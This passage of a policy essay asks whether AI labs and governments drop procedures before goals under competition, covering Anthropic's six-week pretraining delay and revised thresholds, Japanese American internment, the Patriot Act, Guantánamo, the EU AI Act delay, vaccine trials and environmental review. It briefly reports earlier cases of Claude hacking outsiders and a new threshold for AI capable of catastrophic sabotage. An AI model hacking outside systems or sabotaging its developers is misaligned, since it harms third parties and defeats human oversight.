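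He read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded them for whether an ethics structure existed, whether it could influence decisions, how strong competition was, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and the outcome. All four companies had visible policies and teams, but he judged that these had little authority over strategic decisions when pressure was high. He cites Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the spread of responsibility across its engineering, legal, policy and product units. He also cites the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI and its leadership crisis in 2023. He thinks Meta tended to react to problems after deployment.

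Oversight of this kind continues formally but has no effect. However, the study can't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and had a documented dispute about ethics, so he can't compare them with companies that lacked either. Some of the timing also fits poorly with competition as the cause, since Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell in the winter of 2020–21, nearly two years before ChatGPT set off the commercial race.

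Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, which has an older and more developed review system. He concludes that even mature systems remain exposed to pressure, but his finding could also mean that Microsoft's system withstood it. Public documents can't show which reading is right, because a company with effective oversight and one whose staff keep quiet look the same from outside.

He acknowledges that he used only public, secondary sources, coded them alone and interviewed nobody. He presents the result as a framework for further research. It is weak evidence that procedures give way before substantive goals, both because of these limitations and because he didn't ask whether the companies' safety goals had changed along with their procedures.

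### Six weeks

Later in 2026 Anthropic did something that a simple account of racing would not predict. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation. The company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it then had, and so moved the start from November to January. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

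Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after dozens of technical staff had already moved, and that it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

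Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had caused the delay. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had told Congress in a letter that earlier cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, but later walked the letter back. These cases could have made the company more cautious in general, even if Amodei is right that they didn't prompt this decision.

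No earlier rule seems to have required the delay either. In the quoted passage, Amodei refers to a standard the company had "recently" adopted, not to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had stated in April that it was free to pause, and it used that freedom here.

Sceptics question how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including two models released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Yet the same article includes good evidence that the delay was real. In a filing to investors on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it was postponing a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that lies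 in such a document risks legal penalties, but the filing can't confirm that Anthropic delayed for the reasons it gave.

The loss from a six-week delay is also uncertain. Gan's illustrative figures imply that it would reduce a racing lab's expected payoff by roughly 3.5 percent through worse odds alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei said that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely lost much of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that several of Anthropic's safety choices involved large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations compelled some of them.

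Whatever the motives, a company facing close competition spent time on safety work that no customer had asked for. This counts against the strongest version of value erosion, in which competitors give up everything that slows them down.

### Whether the goals changed too

Anthropic still says it aims to prevent catastrophes, but it has changed what it commits to. Its old policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Under the new one, it aims to ensure that its models do the world more good than harm, and it may take into account the risks that rivals create anyway. If every rival becomes more dangerous, a model that would have failed the old requirement could meet the new aim. To its credit, Anthropic promises to say so when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms.

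Anthropic also changed its thresholds. In 2025 one of them was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one for systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences and another for systems that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The sabotage threshold may describe the danger better, and Anthropic still has to report on it, but the company replaced the old threshold just as its models were approaching it. The new table of thresholds also covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer names radiological and nuclear ones. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list further changes to the thresholds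 for biological and chemical weapons and for automated research.

OpenAI narrowed its goals too. In 2023 it tracked persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs, as a category of catastrophic risk. It removed that category in April 2025, in the same revision that added the clause about rivals, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

Both companies revised their goals and procedures together, so the policy texts don't support the claim that they gave up only procedures. Anthropic narrowed its security standard nine months before it dropped the promise to pause. Most of the commitments the companies weakened or dropped could have delayed a model, whether they concerned results or procedure. Anthropic kept reporting on safety and added the Risk Reports, probably because it can write them while it continues training.

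The November 2026 delay better fits the claim that procedure gives way before substantive goals. In February, Anthropic had given up the rule that obliged it to pause. Nine months later it paused anyway, so it was still willing to make sacrifices for safety when no rule required them. But it had not restored anyone else's power to require a pause. Anthropic chose the standard for its next model itself, and in January it will decide whether it has met that standard.

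## Which procedures do governments suspend under pressure, and do they return?

Anthropic dropped its rule about pausing in February 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether the rule will return. Governments have suspended procedures for much longer, and some of these cases are old enough to have an ending. Three kinds of situation make delay costly for a government:

| Situation | Why delay is costly | Competitor | What ends it |
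|---|---|---|---|
| War | The enemy uses the time | Yes | Surrender or a treaty |
| Emergency, such as an epidemic | The damage grows | No | The danger passes |
| Economic rivalry | Customers and investment go elsewhere | Yes | Usually nothing |

An enemy might change its plans if a parliament spends a week debating, but a virus doesn't react to a debate about a lockdown. Only war and rivalry can therefore test how competition affects procedure, while emergencies show the effect of urgency alone. Some cases fall between two rows. After September 2001, for example, the American government spoke of a war on terror, but no one could end it by surrendering on behalf of all terrorists.

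### The removal of Japanese Americans

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 19 February 1942 President Roosevelt signed an order that let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, began issuing exclusion orders on 24 March. The army removed about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry, some 70,000 of them American citizens, first to racetracks and fairgrounds and then to camps behind barbed wire. They got no individual hearings on their loyalty, although people of German and Italian ancestry did.

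In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying at home in San Leandro, California. He was a citizen, and nobody questioned his loyalty. One military order forbade him to leave the area and a later one forbade him to remain, so he could obey both only by reporting to an army "assembly center". The majority accepted the army's judgment that it couldn't quickly tell who was disloyal and that "time was short".

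Justice Murphy, dissenting, disputed the claim that there was no time for hearings. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last person. He noted that Britain had set up 112 boards at the start of the war, which examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in six months. They freed about 64,000 from all special restrictions and interned 2,000. At that pace, American boards starting soon after Pearl Harbor could have heard the 70,000 citizens in under six months and all 112,000 people in just over nine, before the army finished the removal.

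Murphy's comparison flatters the British a little. In the summer of 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, they interned thousands of people whom the boards had already cleared, and released most of them later. That fits the idea that procedure gives way as pressure rises. Hawaii doesn't fit it. Japan had actually attacked Hawaii, yet the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of roughly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry. (They did put the whole territory under martial law, so everyone in Hawaii lost the ordinary courts.)

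Fear of Japan therefore can't fully explain what happened on the mainland. Racial prejudice contributed, since DeWitt wrote of an "enemy race". Commercial competition did too. Murphy quoted an officer of a Californian vegetable growers' association who admitted that his members wanted Japanese farmers gone for selfish reasons, because those farmers undersold white ones.

DeWitt's command did give a reason for distrusting hearings. It argued that a jury that wrongly acquits a thief exposes perhaps one more person to theft, but a board that wrongly clears a spy may lead to thousands of deaths. The Supreme Court later weighed the harm from errors in a similar way in Mr Eldridge's case, but for DeWitt's command the worst error was wrongly clearing someone, not wrongly depriving them. By the command's reasoning, no imperfect hearing is good enough if a single mistake could do enough harm. But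 the same argument would have applied to German and Italian Americans. DeWitt also treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that it was coming, which left innocent people with no way to clear themselves.

The exclusion lasted until December 1944. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, War Department leaders had concluded by the spring of 1943 that nothing justified excluding loyal citizens. More than half of the exclusion period was still to come. The government was by then reviewing loyalty inside the camps, so it did have time for the procedure. Roosevelt still didn't act until the first cabinet meeting after the November 1944 election, a delay the commission attributed to politics.

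The government announced on 17 December 1944 that it would end the mass exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The next day the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Ex parte Endo* that the government couldn't hold an admittedly loyal citizen in a camp. Mitsuye Endo had asked a court in July 1942 to free her, 29 months before the ruling.

Later governments did more than restore the earlier protections. In 1971 Congress prohibited the detention of citizens unless an act of Congress authorised it. A federal judge voided Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers discovered that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000, and in 2018 the Supreme Court repudiated the *Korematsu* decision.

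This case only partly supports the claim that procedures give way before substantive goals. Under the pressure of war, the government dropped hearings while it kept trying to prevent sabotage. But it also gave up equal treatment, which is a substantive commitment. Removing people because of their ancestry would have wronged them almost as badly even if DeWitt had given each of them a hearing first.

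### Forty-five days in 2001

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had passed it by 98 to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, according to Schlager Group's *USA PATRIOT Act*. Congress gave up much of its usual deliberation to move this fast. *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking* (Bendix and Quirk, 2013) reports that the Speaker of the House discarded the version his own chamber had prepared and introduced the Senate's bill on the morning of the vote.

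The Act also weakened a protection for people under investigation. Previously, the FBI could ask a special court for records from only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and had to give specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI ask for "any tangible thing" by stating that it wanted the records for an investigation into terrorism or espionage. A judge still signed each order but had much less to examine, so the check became mostly a formality.

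The FBI uses national security letters to demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. The Act made these letters easier to issue, and Bendix and Quirk found that no member of Congress mentioned them in the 2001 floor debates. Between 2003 and 2005 the FBI issued about 140,000 of the letters.

Members of both parties on the House Judiciary Committee worried about the haste and wanted the new surveillance powers to expire after four years, so that Congress could reconsider them more calmly. Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections but overlooked the letters, which were permanent from the start.

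Congress held nearly two dozen hearings in 2005 to reconsider the 16 sections, but Bendix and Quirk call the debate superficial. Librarians had organised marches against Section 215 because they feared that agents would study people's reading habits, and Congress responded with special protections for library records. A later audit found that the FBI had obtained only 36 orders under the section in five years, none of them for library files. The FBI was gathering far more records through the letters, which the protesters had overlooked.

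In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the USA PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary sections permanent (Yeh and Doyle, 2006, *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). It also added some safeguards, including a right for businesses to challenge the FBI's demands in court. Section 215 and a section on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone stayed temporary, as did a power that Congress had added in 2004.

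Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, traces what happened to these three provisions. Congress extended the two Patriot Act sections nine times, counting short extensions. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had used Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which made the next renewal much harder. The powers lapsed for one day in June 2015 before Congress renewed them with new limits. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and a year later Congress still hadn't revived them. The affected parts of the law went back to their wording of 25 October 2001, except for investigations and offences that had begun before the lapse.

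The stricter standard therefore returned after 18 years, when the powers expired because lawmakers couldn't agree on a wider set of reforms. Without the expiry date, the same disagreement would have left the powers in place. Congress still hadn't held the careful debate it skipped in 2001. EFF notes that the House had just passed another renewal without committee revision or floor amendments.

Bendix and Quirk judge the Patriot Act broadly balanced, but complain that careless drafting also hurt investigators, who waited an average of 147 days for a Section 215 order. They are more troubled that Congress left it to the executive branch to fix the Act's problems. Congress let bills die in committee that would have required the FBI to discard irrelevant records obtained through national security letters, and the Justice Department wrote such a rule itself. A later administration could drop that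 rule without anyone else's approval.

### Six years without a judge

In January 2002 the American government began holding men captured abroad at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. It argued that the base lay outside the reach of American courts, so the men couldn't seek habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner makes his jailer justify the detention to a judge. The courts and Congress then fought over this for four years:

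| Year | Supreme Court | Congress or the government |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Lets detainees petition for habeas corpus | Creates military tribunals to review detentions |
| 2005 | | Removes the right to petition |
| 2006 | Holds that the 2005 law doesn't cover pending cases | Passes another law that does |
| 2008 | Strikes down the 2006 provision | |

The tribunals resembled hearings, but as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) describes them, a detainee had no lawyer, might not learn the most important allegations against him, and faced unlimited hearsay. A man accused of helping a terrorist whose name he doesn't know can do little but deny it. The Court held, 5–4, that this process was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus. The majority also found no credible argument that review by civilian judges would compromise the military's work at the base.

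Human Rights Watch (2008) counted about 270 detainees at the time, most of them held for more than six years without charge or trial. The ruling gave them access to a judge but didn't release anyone. That November, a federal judge examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and five other men and ordered the release of five of the six, including Boumediene, who had been at Guantánamo for nearly seven years.

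Urgency can explain why soldiers in Afghanistan detained a man without a trial in 2001, but not why he still hadn't had a proper hearing in 2005, when he was in a cell thousands of miles away and a hearing would have delayed very little. By then the government had other reasons to resist, such as protecting secret sources and avoiding the embarrassment of having held the wrong people.

### A reasonable trade or a ratchet?

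The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend governments against much of this criticism in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that security and liberty often conflict, and that a sensible government will favour security more when the danger rises. Suppose the police can question a suspect for either one day or five before he sees a judge. In a quiet year, the four extra days prevent almost nothing. After a large attack, they may prevent another attack, so a government that values liberty as much as before will choose five days. It should go back to one day when the danger falls.

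Posner and Vermeule accept that officials make mistakes in emergencies, but note that officials also make them in peacetime, and see no good reason to think that fear makes the mistakes systematically worse. They think judges should defer to the executive until the emergency ends, because judges know less and act more slowly. They also doubt that emergency powers accumulate, since Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, despite two world wars and the Cold War.

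The economist Robert Higgs argued the opposite in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American government's power over the economy. He argued that the government expands in each crisis and shrinks only partway back afterwards. New agencies acquire staff and clients who want them to continue, courts approve measures that later governments can cite, and the public gets used to those measures. In 1933, for example, Roosevelt closed the country's banks in peacetime under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 for use against wartime enemies.

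In his *Korematsu* dissent, Justice Jackson feared the same thing about courts. A military order seldom outlasts the emergency, he wrote, but a ruling that approves it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. He had just seen this happen with a ruling from a year earlier, in which the Court upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans and insisted that it was deciding nothing else. The majority now cited that ruling to support removing them from their homes.

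The American cases give each side something:

| Procedure | Time out of force | What restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from exclusion without a hearing (Japanese Americans) | 2 years 9 months | A government decision, alongside a court ruling |
| Specific facts before the FBI took business records | 18 years | An expiry date and a deadlock |
| A judge's review of detention at Guantánamo | About 6 years | A court ruling |

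All three procedures returned, and the protection against detaining citizens came back stronger, which counts against the claim that governments never give up emergency powers. But Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on governments restoring procedures when the danger falls, and none of these returned for that reason alone. Roosevelt's officials reassessed the danger in 1943, but he left the exclusion in force for more than a year afterward. Congress made most of the temporary Patriot Act powers permanent. A defender could reply that the threat of terrorism never clearly ended, so those powers may not have outlasted their cause. If so, a government facing an open-ended threat may never reach a point where it should give the powers back.

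The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 is a harder case for Posner and Vermeule, because British-style hearings would have taken no longer. Skipping the hearings gained little security, so it was a poor trade even by their own standard. They could fairly answer that one bad decision doesn't prove that governments generally decide worse in wartime. Some of the prejudice also predated the war, since American law already barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens.

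### Evidence from many countries

*Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) compares years with and without a declared state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk were 4 percent in an ordinary year, for example, it would be 7 percent in an emergency year, and democracies would still avoid decline in 93 of every 100 emergency years.

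The study can't show that emergency powers themselves harm democracy. A president who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a pretext, and a civil war can harm democracy even without a declared emergency. Controlling for a country's wealth or conflicts removes only part of this problem, because nobody can measure what a president intends.

*The Bound Executive* (2021), by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, surveyed how more than a hundred countries governed during the early pandemic. Its title is a reply to Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound*, which argued that legislatures and courts can't really constrain a modern executive. Ginsburg and Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments constrained national leaders in many countries. In April 2020, for instance, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the country's security service could keep tracking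 infected people's phones only if parliament passed a law allowing it.

These findings are compatible with Lührmann and Rooney's, since emergencies can be dangerous on average even if many countries keep their checks. But a pandemic is probably an easy case for courts. Governments had little reason to hide infection figures from judges, whereas in a war they can say that revealing their evidence would help the enemy. The virus also wasn't a rival that could exploit a week of argument. Ginsburg and Versteeg's evidence therefore shows that procedure can survive urgency, but it is weaker evidence about how procedure holds up under competition.

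### Europe postpones its AI rules

Economic rivalry is slower and less frightening than war, and governments respond to it with milder measures. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Some duties are procedural. An employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system, and a person must be able to overrule it. Other duties concern results, such as the system's accuracy.

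These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that a law postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems like the hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

One argument for the delay was competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former central banker Mario Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind America and China in technology, partly because of heavy regulation. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

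The other argument was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but it leaves European standards bodies to decide how companies can show this, and they missed their 2025 deadline. Until they finish, a small firm might pay for tests that a regulator later rejects. Europe would have faced this problem even without foreign competitors, though it might have been in less of a hurry to help the companies.

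Critics including European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, replied that the Commission was rolling back people's rights and calling it simplification. Their case is strongest for the simplest procedures, such as telling job applicants that software will rank them. Employers don't need a technical standard to do that, so lawmakers could have kept that duty on schedule and delayed the accuracy tests. A delay also puts companies that spent money to comply on time at a disadvantage, and encourages others to lobby for further delays.

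Rivalry with America and China clearly influenced the postponement, since supporters of the delay cited that rivalry. But the EU delayed procedures and standards for results together, so the case is an example of value erosion and doesn't show that procedures give way before substantive goals.

The effects of the postponement may outlast its end date. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030. A company that launches hiring software in the summer of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet the new requirements for it.

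## When does procedure survive a race or obstruct the goal?

The European Union postponed its AI rules in a rivalry that moves over years. The race for a Covid-19 vaccine took months, with thousands of people dying every day and billions of dollars to be won, yet procedure mostly survived in America and Europe. Procedure therefore doesn't always give way first under competitive pressure. In some areas of ordinary government, procedures have even piled up until they block the goals that people adopted them to serve.

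### The vaccine race

On 8 September 2020 nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had been saying that a vaccine might arrive before the election on 3 November. In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked developers for a median of two months' follow-up, meaning at least half the participants had to be two months past their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The White House had been holding up the guidance, but cleared it the same day the FDA included the criteria in its briefing papers for a public meeting of outside experts. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job".

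With the FDA's agreement, Pfizer also dropped a plan to examine its results after only 32 infections. By the time it looked, there were 94 infections and the election was over. In the final count, 162 people who got a placebo had fallen ill, compared with 8 who got the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). The FDA authorised it on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

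Most of this speed came from doing several things at once:

| Step | What developers and the FDA did in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Companies made doses before they knew the results, often with public money |
| Small and large trials | Companies overlapped them |
| Large trial with a placebo group | Companies completed the main analysis before applying |
| Follow-up | The FDA accepted two months for emergency use and waited for more before full approval |
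| Public meeting of outside experts | The FDA held it the day before it authorised Pfizer's vaccine |

Companies lost time on the steps they kept. AstraZeneca halted its American trial for more than six weeks while investigators examined one participant's illness. Moderna slowed its recruitment to include more black and Hispanic volunteers, although it was level with Pfizer in the race.

### Why the trials survived

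No company could sell a vaccine in America without the FDA's permission, so skipping the trial wouldn't have improved its chance of winning. With nothing to gain by skipping it, a company had enough reason to run the trial even if its own benefit from doing so was tiny.

But the FDA could give way to pressure too. It authorised hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and blood plasma from recovered patients in August, both without convincing trials and after Trump had promoted them. The companies' pledge made this harder to repeat with a vaccine, because the FDA would have had to authorise one before its maker thought it was ready. The leading Western rivals also signed together, so each had less reason to fear that another would apply early. However, the pledge was easy to make, since it carried no penalties and promised little that regulators weren't already demanding.

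Public distrust gave everyone another reason to wait. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would take a Covid vaccine fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. Governments had ordered many doses in advance, so refusals threatened public health more than the companies' immediate sales. But most of the nine companies also sold other medicines, and a scandal could have hurt those sales. Fear of lawsuits was probably a minor reason, since American law shielded the companies from most claims over Covid vaccines.

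Russia took the opposite course and registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. The vaccine was named after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched ahead of America in 1957. The Russian government valued being first to register for its own sake, and both the developer and the regulator answered to that government. A later trial of about 20,000 people put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, though some outside scientists questioned the data.

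Sputnik V therefore fits the ordering claim well, because Russia put off the procedure in a race but kept pursuing a vaccine that worked. Putting off the procedure may have reduced public trust. In February 2021 the pollster Levada found that 62 percent of Russians didn't want Sputnik V. At the start of July fewer than one Russian in six was fully vaccinated, compared with nearly half of Americans. Production problems and an older distrust of officials also contributed to the low vaccination rate.

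A large trial is a procedure for deciding whether to release a vaccine, but people value it mainly because it catches errors. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence that procedures that give people a say would also survive. Trial volunteers did still have to consent before being injected, but regulators required that too.

Procedures that survive a race can also do harm. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before America did, and the economist Alex Tabarrok was among those who thought the FDA much too slow. At that winter's peak, Covid killed an average of more than 3,000 Americans a day. A delay that shifted the whole vaccination campaign by nine days could cause many deaths, even though the first doses were scarce.

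### The procedure fetish

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that American agencies have far too much procedure. Each cost study or comment period may look reasonable on its own, but together they drain an agency's staff and time. Small requirements cause long queues because they need the attention of the same few managers. For example, about four dozen officials in one White House office review between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. The delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election may put them in charge before the agency finishes.

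The groups with the most money use these procedures best. Bagley cites a study of 90 rules on toxic air pollution in which industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. An agency can't tell which comments a judge will later consider vital, so it has to answer nearly all the substantive ones, and a company can overwhelm the agency with technical objections. On Wilson's grid, a comment period that ought to benefit everyone ends up benefiting a client. Bagley also counted 106 court cases about federal regulations from 2015 and 2016, of which regulated companies and their trade associations brought 66 and public interest groups took part in 30.

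Bagley's best example concerns wetlands. The Supreme Court had twice rejected the government's reading of the Clean Water Act, so two agencies set out to define which waters the law protects. Their proposal, which included a loose standard for wetlands near other waters, drew more than a million comments. Most people who commented on that standard found it too vague, and many asked for fixed distances. The agencies agreed. Several states then sued, partly on the ground that the final rule differed too much from the proposal, although many of them had asked for fixed distances themselves. An appeals court blocked the rule. The Trump administration tried to suspend it without taking comments, and another court blocked the suspension. When Bagley wrote, more than seventeen years after the Supreme Court's first decision, about half the states were under the new rule and half under the old ones.

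In this case the procedure survived and the goal of clear protection for water gave way, the reverse of the ordering claim. Bagley's evidence therefore shows that procedures don't always lose to goals. But the agencies had no competitor, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened to the comment period if they had been racing a rival.

The comment requirement also stopped a new administration from suspending a rule immediately, which defenders of procedure would count as a success. Bagley accepts that procedure sometimes protects regulations he likes. But he thinks it favours opponents of government over time, because governments need new rules as the world changes, and every extra step makes those rules harder to adopt.

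### Ten years of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency must consider alternatives and respond to public comments, but it may then choose a harmful option. The law is therefore almost purely procedural, and opponents of a project can sue if the agency neglects a step.

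The longest form of review is the environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives these durations, from the official notice that a study is starting to the final statement:

| Statements completed in | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median duration in years | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Share finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% |

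A few extremely long reviews raise the average. Fifteen environmental impact statements took between 13 and 14 years. According to the R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays*, the average review time rose from 3.4 years in 2010 to 5.2 in 2016, when the median statement was 490 pages long.

Nobody has good figures for the total cost. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Energy Department paid outside contractors a median of $1.4 million per impact statement, but most agencies didn't track their spending. The delay can cost more than the documents. If a wind farm's benefits exceed its costs by $100 million, postponing it by a year at 5 percent interest loses about $5 million, before counting the pollution from the coal plant that keeps running meanwhile. The example is plausible because the Center for Growth and Opportunity found that solar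 and wind projects have the longest impact statements.

Defenders reply that environmental review gets blamed for other people's delays. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that it is rarely the main reason a project takes so long. The Council on Environmental Quality's figures for how long reviews take include months when an applicant ran out of money or changed the plans, so it is fair to object to using them to measure how much the law delays projects. The Council also estimates that about 99 percent of reviews take a shorter form, but the remaining 1 percent includes many of the largest projects.

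Reviews can also get faster without a repeal. The median time for statements finished in 2024 was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) claimed that agencies had achieved this while "engaging early with communities". The durations support the claim about speed but don't show whether residents gained or lost influence. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but it can't explain much of the improvement because most of these reviews began earlier.

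The review process has since come under competitive pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the central regulations that told agencies how to conduct reviews, and Congress let developers pay extra for a one-year deadline. The American plan that declared a race for dominance in AI also called for new exemptions for data centres. A procedure that had grown for half a century seems to have given way to the race, as the ordering claim predicts. But Trump also wanted fewer reviews for oil and gas, so the race for AI was only one of his reasons.

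### Will people wait for a better procedure?

Bagley doubts that extra procedures make people respect an agency more. Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, tested this with 5,805 Americans. In one experiment, participants read that the aviation regulator was considering raising the retirement age for pilots, then rated the regulator from 1 to 7. It scored 4.42 when it decided alone and 4.57 when it invited written comments, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored 5.05 when it first brought together airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers to discuss the options, and then invited comments.

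In a second experiment, participants chose between procedures that took different lengths of time. They preferred the most popular kinds of participation even when these took much longer than regulations usually take.

This is a good argument against cutting all participation, but it partly supports Bagley, because the procedure that American law normally requires had the least effect. The participants also had little at stake. A pilot nearing retirement might care more about the decision than about the discussion, as people did in Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments.

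### Procedures that leave power alone

Bagley complains that procedures stop governments from acting, whereas Monika Zalnieriute argues in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* (2023) that they let companies continue as before. She accepts that audits and hearings can make automated decisions more accurate and fair. But she thinks they also make the power of a few companies look legitimate and distract the public from larger questions, such as whether those companies should have so much power.

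One of Zalnieriute's examples is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. If the board restores a woman's photograph after a moderator wrongly removed it, she gets something like due process. But the board doesn't decide how much data Facebook collects about her or how it makes money from her attention, so the company can accept many such rulings without changing its business. Zalnieriute also cites 26 studies of European and American privacy laws and says none found a meaningful effect on people's privacy. She would rather tax and break up AI companies, ban some practices, and run some services as public utilities.

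If she is right, a procedure's survival in a competitive industry is sometimes a bad sign, because companies keep the procedures that don't affect anything they care about. Substantive rules would still need procedure, since a regulator that bans a practice has to inspect companies and hear their side before it fines them.

Hartzog (2024), in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, expects AI companies to take all the data they can and people to get used to it, so rules that merely require transparency and consent won't restrain the companies. Competition is part of his reason. Google held back from offering facial recognition because it feared the consequences, and then Clearview AI and PimEyes offered it anyway. Under a consent rule, a cautious company can decline to collect faces while a rival gets millions of people to click "agree".

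Hartzog wants legal duties, design rules, protective defaults and "dead ends" for data. His objection to consent is strongest when people give it by clicking past a notice, which is rarely consent in the full sense. A rule that secured real consent might restrain companies considerably, and they would resist it partly for that reason.

### The case for cheap procedures

Herbosch reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, arguing that lawmakers should generally prefer procedural rules for AI to substantive ones because substantive rules limit what developers can build. He recommends a few narrow procedures that do a lot of good for little money, such as requiring developers to document how they tested a system. He criticises Europe's AI Act for imposing broad requirements that fit poorly with existing law, but considers its record-keeping and information duties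 among its best parts.

These records matter because other people can use them. Illinois requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring. The notice lets a rejected applicant who might never have suspected the software ask whether it discriminated against her. If she sues, the company's test records may help her prove that it did.

Zalnieriute could reply that Herbosch's rules are easy to follow because they require so little of companies, and that a firm can keep excellent records of a harmful system. But Herbosch proposes to connect the records to existing laws against discrimination and negligence, which do have consequences. His proposal is less convincing where no such law applies. If training on an author's books is legal, the records let her learn what happened but don't give her any power to refuse.

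Cost is also harder to judge than he suggests. Keeping a record of a test costs little when a company runs the test anyway. But in opposing California's AB 412, EFF argued that developers often can't find out which copyrighted works they have used, and a duty to document those works could be very expensive for a small firm.

### Who can enforce it?

Procedures may pile up where an identifiable group can enforce them and disappear where nobody can. This would explain why Bagley sees too many procedures while authors whose books trained a chatbot see too few:

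| Procedure | Who could enforce it in time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large vaccine trials in America | The FDA | Survived, with shorter follow-up |
| A large trial of Sputnik V | Nobody independent of the Russian government | Came after registration |
| American environmental review | Opponents of a project, by suing | Grew for decades |
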